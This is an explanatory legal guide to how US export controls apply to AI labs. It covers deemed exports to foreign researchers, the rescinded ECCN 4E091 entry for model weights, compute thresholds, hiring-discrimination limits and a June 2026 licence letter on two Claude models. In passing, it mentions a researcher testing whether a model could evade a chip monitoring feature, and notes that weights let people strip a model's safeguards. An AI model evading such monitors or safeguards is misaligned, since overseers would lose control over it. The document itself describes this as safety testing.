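Showing foreign staff a transcript that contains controlled technology is a deemed export.

Suppose a lab in San Francisco has a transcript with an unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen. Three people want to read it: a British citizen, a Singaporean citizen on a work visa, and a Chinese citizen with a green card. The green card holder doesn't count as a foreign person, so the lab can show it to her. If the method falls under the EAR, the lab may well not need a licence to show it to the British reader, since Britain belongs to the Australia Group, but it probably needs one for the Singaporean reader. If the method falls under the ITAR, the lab needs authorisation for both. If the transcript is about intrusion software, License Exception ACE probably covers both. If it contains only textbook biology, everyone can read it.

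The Singaporean might also run the test herself. If she writes the questions from her own expertise, she hasn't received anything from the lab. The risk is that the model replies with something controlled. Just Security points out that this is more likely with internal models, which may be more capable than the public version and lack its safeguards. It recommends a technology control plan like those universities and defence contractors use, with logs of what staff ask the model, checks on who has access, and training. Logs won't stop the model from giving her a controlled answer, but they will help the lab work out afterwards what she saw and whether it has anything to report to BIS.

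## What did the AI Diffusion Rule do to model weights, and what remains of it?

For 22 months, the Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. Companies needed a licence or a licence exception to send the weights of the largest closed models anywhere in the world, including to close allies. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it on 19 November 2026. No entry now mentions model weights, so the unpublished weights of a general-purpose model are most likely EAR99. The old entry still matters because it is the only general rule for weights that BIS has written, and BIS would probably start from it if it wrote another.

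### What ECCN 4E091 covered

Under the rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" (weights) of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations", subject to some exclusions. Operations are the arithmetic steps of training. The count includes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and later stages such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data.

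BIS used a very simple network to show how to count operations. If the network has N parameters, running one piece of data through it takes 2N operations, and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion pieces of text would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. Safety training counted like any other training, so if the developer then spent 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, the total would reach 1.01 × 10²⁶ and the entry would cover the weights.

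Training on text generated by another model could also push a model over the threshold. If more than ten percent of the training operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too.

Suppose a company trained a small model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a fifth of those operations used unpublished transcripts from a closed model that had taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Adding the two figures would have given a total of at least 12 × 10²⁵, so the small model would have been covered. If the transcripts had accounted for only eight percent of the training, or the company had published them, the total would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁵. Alignment teams often train one model on another's output, so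 they would have had to track this share.

BIS measured models by their training operations because it considered these "a reasonable proxy" for performance, though it planned to consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control smaller models because companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It controlled weights rather than chatbots mainly because someone who has the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and because a single stolen copy can spread anywhere at almost no cost.

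A new provision, section 734.9(l), also made foreign-made weights above the threshold subject to the EAR if the developer had trained them on advanced chips or computers that were themselves subject to the EAR. A British company that trained such a model in London on American chips would have needed to comply with US rules before sending the weights to Zurich. Retraining the model on other hardware wouldn't have removed that requirement.

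### Where the weights could go

The licence requirement was worldwide, but BIS made an exception for companies from 18 foreign destinations: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The list also included the United States, which mattered for American companies' foreign offices. It excluded Switzerland, Singapore, India, Israel and many EU members, including Poland and Austria.

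Licence Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) was the only licence exception available for model weights. It allowed a developer to send covered weights to an organisation headquartered in a favoured destination. The organisation could receive them anywhere except Macau and the countries in group D:5, which includes China. It had to store them in a facility that met certain security guidelines, even in a favoured destination such as the UK or Japan.

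A developer who couldn't use the exception had to apply for a licence. If the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the favoured destinations, BIS would apply a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse. For favoured destinations it planned a presumption of approval, but this appears only in the preamble, the explanation BIS publishes alongside a rule. Another passage in the preamble applies a presumption of denial to "every license application" for the most advanced models' weights. The regulation itself limits that presumption to recipients with headquarters or parents outside the favoured destinations, so a British applicant would have had the stronger argument that it didn't apply to them.

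### What the control left out

ECCN 4E091 did not apply to published weights, however large the model. BIS wrote that no open-weight model was known to have passed 10²⁶ training operations at the time, and that for now the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. It listed safety research by small, independent groups as one of those benefits. A company could therefore have published its largest model's weights without a licence, but would have needed one to send them privately to a university in Zurich.

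The entry also excluded closed models that fell behind the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal weights if better ones could be downloaded. Under Note 2 to the entry, a closed model was excluded if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model on a range of widely used benchmarks. The preamble simplifies this test, describing the excluded models as "less powerful" than the most powerful open model.

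For example, if matching the best open model would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would have been outside the control, even if secret methods had made it better than the open model. That result conflicts with the preamble. The case is plausible, because BIS itself believed that secret methods let closed developers get more from the same amount of computing. The open model's figure was also not supposed to fall as methods improved, so an excluded model would normally have stayed excluded. Developers could classify their own models using government guidance, if any had been issued, or ask BIS to do it.

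The rule placed no new restriction on API access. BIS based the control on where weights were physically located so that people abroad could keep using the models through apps and APIs. A researcher in India could have sent a covered model thousands of test prompts, but couldn't have received a copy of its weights without a licence.

### Retraining an open model

If someone takes open weights, trains them further and keeps the result private, the new weights are unpublished. BIS didn't want to discourage ordinary fine-tuning, so Note 1 excluded these derived models unless the extra training was large. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation's own text takes precedence.)

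If a new developer retrains an open model that was trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training added determines whether the retrained version is controlled. This assumes that Note 2 doesn't exclude that version for being behind the best open model.

| | Developer adds 3 × 10²⁵ | Developer adds 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 11 × 10²⁵ | 10.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 25 percent of the total | 2.75 × 10²⁵ | 2.65 × 10²⁵ |
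| Fixed limit | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Limit that applies | 2.75 × 10²⁵ | 2.65 × 10²⁵ |
| Does 4E091 cover the new weights? | Yes, because 3 is more than 2.75 | No, because 2.6 is less than 2.65 |

Both totals exceed 10²⁶, so both models would have been covered if their developer had trained them from scratch. The 25 percent is a share of the total, including the extra training, so it equals one third of the original training, or about 2.67 × 10²⁵ operations for the model in the table.

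The calculation depends on an ambiguous cross-reference. Note 1 uses 25 percent of the operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry has both a Technical Note 2 and an ordinary Note 2. Technical Note 2 defines "operations" as all of a model's training, which gives the results in the table. The ordinary Note 2 concerns the number of operations needed to match the best open model. If that number were 8 × 10²⁵, a quarter of it would be 2 × 10²⁵, so the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ would apply. Adding 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations would then bring the model under control. Adding 3 × 10²⁵ would do so under either interpretation.

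The wording favours Technical Note 2, since the entry defines operations there. But if the percentage refers to the total, the fixed limit can never make a difference, because ECCN 4E091 applied only to models with a total of at least 10²⁶ operations, and a quarter of that is already 2.5 × 10²⁵. This is a good argument against that reading, since it is odd for a regulation to include a number that has no effect. BIS never had to settle the question. A cautious developer would have stayed below 2.5 × 10²⁵.

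Few safety projects would have come near either limit. A team that fine-tunes an open model to study deception, for instance, typically uses a tiny fraction of the operations used to train the original. The test would have mattered more to companies that build commercial products by giving open models extensive further training.

### Papers, evaluators and visiting fellows

The Diffusion Rule would have changed almost nothing for papers, because ECCN 4E091 covered only a model's weights. A team could have described its training methods, architecture or evaluation results without considering the entry.

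Researchers often change a model's behaviour with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train separately and attach to the original. An adapter for a covered model probably counted as parameters, because its values came from "subsequent training". Emailing one to a colleague in Singapore before publication might therefore have needed a licence, even though an adapter does nothing without the rest of the model. 4E091 didn't cover records of a model's internal activity, because a model computes those numbers afresh each time it runs and doesn't learn them in training.

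The rule would have made a much bigger difference to outside testing if an American company had wanted to send a covered model's weights to a foreign group. Evaluators can learn a good deal through an API, but some tests, such as checking how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, require the weights.

| Evaluator | Result under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|
| A London organisation with compliant storage | No licence, under Licence Exception AIA |
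| The same organisation without compliant storage | Licence needed, probably with a presumption of approval |
| The London organisation's office in Singapore, with compliant storage | No licence, under Licence Exception AIA |
| A university in Zurich | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| A London subsidiary of a Singaporean company | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| The London organisation's office in Beijing | Licence needed; the preamble has a presumption of denial, but the regulation has none for this case |
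| Any of these, through an API | No new restriction |

The company could also have invited the evaluators to California. Giving a foreign visitor the weights there would have been a deemed export, but BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of any organisation headquartered in the United States or another favoured destination, not just the developer. A permanent employee of the London organisation could therefore have worked with the weights in the company's office without a licence.

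The exemption depended on the employer's headquarters and the type of job, regardless of the employee's nationality. A Chinese engineer with a permanent position at the American company needed no licence under the new requirement. But ECCN 4E091 had a separate anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea, which the exemption didn't mention, so an Iranian engineer might still have needed a licence.

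Visiting fellows would have had more trouble. Many people enter alignment research through fellowships that last a few months, and a student on a three-month placement is hardly a permanent regular employee. The preamble describes the exemption more broadly, as covering "persons employed by" the relevant companies, which could include a fellow on a short paid contract, but the regulation uses the narrower phrase and defines it by reference to section 734.20(d)(2). An unpaid visitor or a student supported by a university grant wouldn't have fitted even the preamble's description.

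For a Brazilian fellow, the company would have needed a licence that BIS was likely to refuse. A British fellow's position was less clear, because Licence Exception AIA was available to organisations "headquartered" in favoured destinations, and a student has no headquarters. BIS might have allowed the exception anyway, or approved a licence, but finding out could easily have taken much of a three-month fellowship. The wording leads to the strange result that a British student would have needed more paperwork than a Chinese permanent employee.

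A company could have avoided the problem by giving fellows an open-weight model, a closed model below the threshold, or access to the large model through an internal API. An interpretability fellow needs more than the model's answers, so the company might have run the fellow's code on its own servers and returned only records of the model's internal activity. This would have been slower, and the company would have had to make sure the code couldn't copy the weights.

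### From non-enforcement to rescission

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the end of the Biden administration, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. But exporters didn't have to comply with it until 15 May 2025, or with its security guidelines for stored weights until 15 January 2026.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the new administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. That title makes a common mistake, because BIS had not yet rescinded the rule. An update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* more accurately describes BIS as having "initiated a rescission" that it would formalise later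 in the Federal Register.

Many sources date the rescission to May 2025 for this reason, but others give January 2025. The January date may come from confusion with Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked that month. The Diffusion Rule's description of model weights came from that order, but revoking the order didn't repeal the rule.

ECCN 4E091 therefore stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A company that sent covered weights to Zurich without a licence in July 2025 would technically have broken the rule, though BIS had said publicly that it would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. A careful company had some reason to keep following the rule, because an announcement is easier to reverse than a regulation.

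The announcement also led to a procedural dispute. On 19 November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to decide whether the press release of 13 May was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress, which can then overturn them. GAO took up the question in decision B-337935. The dispute was about Congress's power to review the announcement, and ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations throughout.

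BIS tried once to replace the Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). An earlier entry in the government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined system for exporting American AI technology. No general rule for weights took effect in place of the Diffusion Rule. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two Claude models in June 2026, it sent their developer a letter and did not enforce ECCN 4E091.

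The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. In the new rule's summary, the bureau confirmed that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The new rule mostly uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", a change that a footnote attributes to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore what earlier rules called an advanced AI chip, and the term doesn't imply that a model has any particular level of ability.

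### What governs weights now

The rescission removed every part of the Diffusion Rule that dealt specifically with weights. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, lists the main deletions:

- ECCN 4E091 and its worldwide licence requirement
- section 734.9(l), which had covered weights trained abroad on controlled chips
- a warning to cloud companies about training covered models for customers with parent companies outside the favoured destinations
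- the definition of "model weights" in section 772.1.

BIS also removed Licence Exception AIA. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of a provision on foreign-made chips, so Gayed's statement that BIS rescinded the entire Diffusion Rule is slightly too strong. Neither remaining provision applies to model weights.

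Weights therefore go through the same steps as any other item. Published weights remain outside the EAR. Unpublished weights are EAR99 unless the model is unusual. For example, a model trained specifically for a weapon or for delivering intrusion software might match another entry. A company that holds EAR99 weights needs a licence only if the destination, recipient or use requires one, or if BIS has sent it a letter requiring one.

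In some cases this is a big change from the Diffusion Rule as written. If no letter or other restriction applies, a company can now send a large closed model's weights without a licence to the university in Zurich, the Brazilian fellow, or an ordinary Chinese company that isn't on the Entity List. The control list alone no longer prevents this, though it seems very unlikely that a leading American developer would do it with its best model, or that BIS would let it happen without sending a letter.

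Weights that a foreign company trains abroad are also no longer subject to the EAR merely because the company used American chips. They could still be subject for other reasons, for example if the company started from an American developer's unpublished weights.

The rescission reopens the question of whether weights are technology or software. BIS classified them as technology under ECCN 4E091, although the rule's preamble described AI models as "software programs". If weights are software, they look more like object code than source code, since a computer uses them directly and people can't usefully read or edit them. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, so giving a copy to a foreign colleague in the United States might then not be an export.

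BIS's treatment of weights in 2025 is the best evidence of how the agency views them, but it was part of a rule that no longer exists. While weights are EAR99, the agency's view will seldom matter, because most deemed exports of EAR99 technology need no licence. It would matter a great deal if BIS controlled weights again or sent a letter requiring a licence for releases to foreign employees.

BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, which means it took effect immediately but BIS may still revise it. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, so laboratories and evaluators can ask BIS to state how it now classifies weights.

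## What may a foreign researcher at an American lab see?

A foreign researcher at an American AI lab can currently see, without a licence, nearly everything a safety team produces. Explaining an unpublished method to her may legally count as an export, but alignment methods are normally EAR99, and most exports of EAR99 technology need no licence. The main exceptions are some chip technology, the dangerous biological and cyber material in some evaluations, and anything BIS has restricted by letter. In June 2026, for example, BIS used a letter to bar Anthropic's foreign staff from two models.

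The deemed-export rule affects a large part of the field. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Among the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The share who count as foreign under the EAR must be smaller than these figures suggest, because many people who studied abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents. The figures are also four years old.

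### Who is a foreign person?

Under the EAR, everyone is a foreign person except US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) and "protected individuals", who are mainly refugees and people granted asylum. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* cites section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, an anti-discrimination law, as the source of this last category.

Neither the type of visa nor a pending application affects whether a researcher counts as a foreign person. An Indian engineer who has waited eight years for a green card is a foreign person until she gets it. While she waits, however, she is a "US person" under section 744.6, the rule on supporting weapons programmes and military intelligence.

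Organisations can be foreign persons too. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* lists foreign companies, international organisations and foreign governments, including their diplomatic missions, as foreign persons. If a lab hosts a delegation from a foreign AI institute, it has to consider the institute as well as the individual visitors.

Passing technology to someone in the United States who isn't a foreign person is not an export at all, under section 734.18.

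### Which nationality counts?

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) current text of Section 734.13, a release to a researcher who has lived in several countries is treated as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". The older version, quoted by the University of Washington, referred to the person's "home country or countries", which was more open to dispute. BIS explains in its FAQs that, as a general policy, it uses the status the person obtained last.

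| Researcher | Country that counts under the EAR |
|---|---|
| A Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident of Canada in 2023 | Canada |
| A British citizen from birth who became a permanent resident of Singapore in 2024 | Singapore |
| A Canadian citizen since 2019 who was born in Iran | Canada |
| A Chinese citizen who spent six years in London on temporary work visas | China |
| A Chinese citizen with a US green card | None, because the rule doesn't apply |

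This test is easy to apply but rather crude. The Chinese citizen in the first row is treated as Canadian even if she lived in Canada only briefly, while the one who spent six years in London is still treated as Chinese.

The State Department uses a stricter test for the arms rules (ITAR). According to the University of Pittsburgh, it looks at a person's country of birth and all current citizenships. An Iranian-born Canadian could see a controlled chip design on the same terms as any other Canadian, but the lab would have to take Iran into account before showing her ITAR-controlled weapons data. A lab that handles both kinds of material needs to record each person's country of birth and all current citizenships.

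### What is a release?

Under section 734.15, technology or source code can be released to a foreign person through a visual or other inspection that "reveals" it, or through an oral or written exchange. In either case the information has to be subject to the EAR, so reading a preprint aloud to a foreign colleague is not a release.

An inspection counts as a release only if the person learns something controlled from it. A Brazilian visitor who walks past rows of AI servers sees closed metal boxes and doesn't learn how to develop or produce a server. If an engineer opens one and explains the board layout, the visit may well count as a release.

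**Source code and object code.** The deemed-export rule in section 734.13 covers source code but not object code. BIS doesn't explain why in that section, but the likely reason is that people can learn how a program works by reading its source code, whereas running the compiled program usually shows them only what it does.

The exclusion for object code applies only to transfers within the United States, so emailing a compiled program to Toronto is an ordinary export. The exclusion also doesn't cover technology that a compiled program displays. A lab may give a foreign engineer the software for viewing chip designs without making a deemed export, but the designs she opens with it are still technology.

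**Potential access.** Suppose an Iranian researcher has permission to open every folder on a lab's network, including one that contains a controlled chip design. The design has not been released to her, because she has never opened that folder or otherwise inspected the design, and nobody has discussed it with her.

Section 734.15 requires an actual inspection or exchange for a release, so potential access alone should not count. Section 734.18(c) might then seem unnecessary, since it provides that the ability to access encrypted technology is not a release if the encryption meets certain conditions. The more natural explanation for it is that BIS wanted to reassure companies that store encrypted files with outside providers.

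That provision applies only if the data is unclassified and encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be at least as effective, and nobody may intentionally store the data in a country under a US arms embargo. An ordinary shared drive probably doesn't qualify, because the company that runs it can usually read the files. A lab that uses one has to rely on the wording of section 734.15 and on access logs that show who opened which files.

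**Passwords.** A release can happen without anyone intending to share the technology. Section 734.15(b) covers any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person". If the Iranian researcher borrows a colleague's password and opens the chip design, she causes a release to herself and needs the same authorisation that the lab would need to send the design to Iran. Under section 734.19, the colleague also needs authorisation if he knows that sharing the password will lead to an unauthorised release.

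### Do the advanced-chip controls apply to foreign colleagues?

US export controls mostly don't restrict what a foreign researcher at an American lab may see. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration "generally exempted most of the emerging tech controls" from the deemed-export rule because it was worried about the effect on American business.

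The regulations support his claim about advanced chips. As of June 2026, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* sets licence requirements for advanced AI chips, the computers built from them, and related software and technology. Paragraph (a)(6)(iv) exempts deemed exports from these requirements. BIS wrote narrower exemptions for some other technologies.

| Technology or software | Exempt from the licence requirement in section 742.6 when a lab shows it to a foreign colleague in the US? |
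|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips and computers | Yes, for every nationality |
| High-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips | Yes, for every nationality |
| Certain advanced chip-making equipment | Yes, for every nationality |
| Gate-all-around transistors and quantum computing | Yes, unless the colleague's country is in group D:1 or D:5 |
| Items in the temporary category 0Y521 | No exemption in that paragraph |

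China is in both D:1 and D:5. For most of the technologies in the fourth row, however, eCFR shows an exemption for anyone already working for the company on 6 September 2024, whatever their nationality. A Chinese quantum engineer hired in August 2024 can therefore keep seeing the company's controlled technology, including later versions, while one hired that October needs a licence to see the same files. For gate-all-around technology, the regulations instead refer staff from D:1 and D:5 countries to a separate general licence, a standing authorisation that companies can use without applying.

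McGuire's description is broadly right, though Chinese citizens benefit less than others. Model weights had a separate exemption under ECCN 4E091 for permanent regular employees of certain companies.

Under the chip exemption, a company may be able to show the design of an advanced AI chip to a Chinese engineer in San Jose without a licence, even though it would need one to email the same design to Shanghai. The government evidently accepted some risk that the engineer would take the knowledge home, presumably because American chip companies employ many foreign engineers.

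The exemption removes only the licence requirements for regional stability. If an entry also lists national security or anti-terrorism as a reason for control, the lab has to check the person's country under that reason too. This matters particularly for Iranian staff, because the anti-terrorism controls apply to only a few countries, including Iran.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended section 742.6 in November 2026. BIS mentions no change for deemed exports in its summary of the rule, so the exemption has probably survived, but a lab should check the current text before relying on it.

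### A week at a San Francisco lab

Suppose Lin, a Chinese citizen, joined the alignment team of a San Francisco AI company in 2025 on an H-1B visa for specialised jobs. She has no permanent residence outside China and no ties to a listed organisation. BIS has not sent the company a letter about its models.

On Monday, Lin reads six preprints and a colleague's manuscript under review at a conference. The preprints are published, and the manuscript probably falls within the provision for drafts. She also reads an internal memo about a failed training method, which nobody plans to publish. The memo may be technology subject to the EAR, but it is EAR99, so the company doesn't need a licence to show it to her.

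At a whiteboard, a colleague shows a Chinese researcher an unpublished method for detecting deception in a model. If the explanation contains "technology" as the export regulations define it, it is a deemed export to China. It still doesn't need a licence, because the method isn't on the control list and China isn't under a general embargo.

The answer could change if Lin were a visiting researcher still employed by a Chinese university on the Entity List. The company would then have to ask whether teaching her the method amounted to exporting it to the university. The answer would also change if the company knew that Lin was passing what she learned to a military-intelligence agency.

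On Wednesday, Lin edits the program that trains the company's models. The company gives her access to the source code, which counts as a release once she opens the files. Like the method, the code is EAR99 and needs no licence. Some of it makes the company's AI chips run faster, but the entries for chip and computer software don't cover it because it is for using the chips, not developing or producing them.

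Lin then opens a module that encrypts model weights on disk. Section 734.17 has a separate definition of export for encryption software under ECCN 5D002, which covers sending it abroad or transferring it within the United States to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate. That definition doesn't include showing source code to a colleague, so Lin can probably read the module. But know-how about the encryption that isn't in the code is technology, and the ordinary deemed-export rule applies to it. The company should classify that know-how before anyone explains it to her.

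On Thursday, Lin copies the weights of an unreleased model to her workstation to study its internal activity. This needs no licence now that ECCN 4E091 is gone.

If BIS controlled weights again without exempting employees, the control would heavily affect people like Lin. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone wouldn't apply to customers who use a model over an API, but would apply to foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needs to fix the problems that worry the government. He also expects such a control to make it much harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

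The company is helping a chip maker build a monitoring feature into an advanced AI chip. On Friday, Lin joins the project to test whether a model could evade the feature. The chip's unpublished design is probably controlled technology under 3E001. The company can show her the design without a licence, assuming the exemption for deemed exports is still in place and no other reason for control applies to China.

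One folder from the chip maker explains how to manufacture the chip's gate-all-around transistors. That information falls under 3E905, and because Lin is a Chinese citizen, the ordinary exemption doesn't cover her. The company needs a licence to show her the folder unless the general licence applies. Leaving the folder out would be simpler, since she is unlikely to need it to test a monitoring feature.

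On Saturday, Lin flies to Shanghai to visit her parents and takes her work laptop. Taking its files out of the country is an ordinary export under section 734.13, even if an American carries them, so the exemption for deemed exports no longer applies.

The chip design on the laptop needs a licence, but the EAR99 memos don't as long as Lin doesn't share them with a prohibited recipient. Encrypting the disk probably doesn't remove that requirement, because the provision for encrypted data excludes data intentionally stored in a group D:5 country, and China is one. Many companies would give Lin an empty laptop for the trip.

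### Foreign staff in an overseas office

The company's London office has to follow similar rules. If it shows US-controlled technology to an employee from a third country, the EAR treat this as a deemed re-export to the employee's country. Section 734.20 contains several exemptions that a company in California can't use for its own staff.

The simplest exemption applies when the office may lawfully receive the technology and knows that the employee's country could also receive it without a specific licence. This covers nearly all alignment work. For listed technology, another exemption covers permanent and regular employees who are nationals only of countries in group A:5, which are close US allies.

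For permanent employees from other countries, the office needs effective procedures against diversion and has to meet one of several further conditions. One condition is that the employee has a security clearance from the host government. Another involves the following steps:

- The office screens the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries in group D:5 and has the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement.
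- It maintains a technology security plan that includes the screening procedure.
- It keeps the screening records for five years or for as long as the person works there, whichever is longer, and gives them to BIS on request.

Nationality alone doesn't bar anyone under this condition, but BIS presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in a D:5 country poses a risk of diversion.

A foreign company in London that may lawfully hold a controlled design could show it to a Chinese employee after screening him, while an American company in San Francisco might need a licence to show him the same design. The domestic rule depends only on citizenship and residence, while the overseas screening covers the person's actual connections. Screening seems the better way to identify people who might pass technology on, but it requires a company to investigate its employees' private lives.

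### What employers do

An employer has to consider export controls before a foreign researcher's first day. According to *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026), a company that petitions for an H-1B worker must certify on Form I-129 either that it needs no export licence to release controlled technology to the worker, or that it needs one and will obtain it before giving the worker access.

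For most alignment researchers, the company can truthfully choose the first option. Before ticking that box, it has to know what the person will work on, how the EAR classify that material, and which country the EAR treat as the person's own. Otherwise it is making an unsupported statement to the government.

The certification can also go out of date. Lin's employer may have filed the form when she was going to study language models, before assigning her to the chip project. The deemed-export rule applies to each new release, so the company needs to check again when she changes projects or BIS changes the control list. The rule also applies to foreign students and exchange visitors whose visas don't involve this form, so a lab that checks only its H-1B petitions will miss them.

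Upadhyay recommends that employers classify their technology, check which licences each foreign worker would need based on citizenship, and restrict access until they know. She says "certain AI model training parameters" may need authorisation. That advice was defensible in February 2026, when the regulations still had an entry for model weights, though BIS wasn't enforcing it. A lab that followed the advice literally now could lock foreign researchers out of ordinary training work for no legal reason.

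Companies and universities that hold controlled technology often write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see which material and how the organisation keeps others out. The overseas rules in section 734.20 suggest that BIS considers screening, signed undertakings and records that officials can inspect to be adequate.

An AI lab's plan can be short if it is specific. Most of the lab's files are EAR99, so the plan needs to identify the few that aren't, such as a pathogen protocol in an evaluation transcript, an unpublished exploit or a manufacturing process from a chip supplier. Keeping these in separate folders with named readers and access logs protects them better than barring all foreign staff from the main code repository, and foreign researchers would lose access to very little.

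If a foreign researcher needs to see restricted material and no exception applies, the company applies to BIS for a deemed-export licence. The researcher must not see the material while the application is pending, even if the company expects BIS to approve it.

Recent enforcement cases are a poor guide to how strictly BIS would treat a research lab. None of the three that Upadhyay describes was an EAR penalty for what a foreign employee saw in an American office. Boeing's $51 million penalty is the closest, because the violations included unauthorised transfers of defence data to foreign persons, but that case arose under the State Department's arms rules. Seagate's $300 million penalty was for shipments to a restricted foreign company, and the Cadence case concerned sales of chip-design tools.

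### When caution becomes discrimination

A lab that hired only US citizens as a precaution would probably break the law. Section 1324b generally forbids employers with at least four employees to discriminate by citizenship status against "protected individuals", who include citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents. The EAR take their definition of protected individuals from this law.

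Export controls do not justify excluding these people, because none of them is a foreign person under the EAR. The law allows an employer to discriminate where another law or regulation requires it, but the deemed-export rule does not require excluding green-card holders. A job advertisement for an alignment researcher that says "US citizens only, due to export controls" is therefore wrong about export law and probably violates employment law.

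People on temporary visas have less protection. Section 1324b doesn't protect them from discrimination by citizenship status, so a lab may generally decline to sponsor visas. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers with at least fifteen employees from discriminating by national origin. A lab that sponsors British researchers but rejects everyone born in China would have trouble defending the policy when the work is EAR99 and needs no licence for either group. Country of birth is an especially weak ground because the EAR use a person's latest citizenship or permanent residence.

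The Justice Department published guidance on this conflict in April 2023, together with a settlement in which General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 civil penalty. The department had found that the company combined its export-control checks with its process for verifying that new employees could work in the United States, and that the combined process required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. They didn't need one to prove their right to work, and the deemed-export rule didn't apply to them.

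The guidance advises employers to keep export-control checks separate from employment verification. A lab can ask about citizenship and residence to decide whether a particular release needs a licence, but it shouldn't use the answers to demand extra documents for verification. It is also safer to ask only when the job involves controlled technology, which most alignment jobs don't.

It is hard to tell how actively the government will pursue such cases now. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export controls to turn away refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in February 2025, but the law is still in force. A rejected applicant has to file a charge with the department first, but if it hasn't brought a complaint within 120 days, she can generally take the case to an administrative law judge herself.

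## Is using an AI model an export, and what did the June 2026 order on two Claude models show?

Using an AI model over the internet is probably not an export under the current EAR. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the provider's servers. BIS opinions since 2009 have treated such remote use as outside the rules. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign national, and Anthropic took this to cover ordinary use. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. No court is known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the department could issue a similar one.

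### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

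At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

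The June 2026 order was an is-informed letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a rule. BIS uses such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and a public restriction often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter covered most of the world's population, whereas these letters usually concern specific counterparties.

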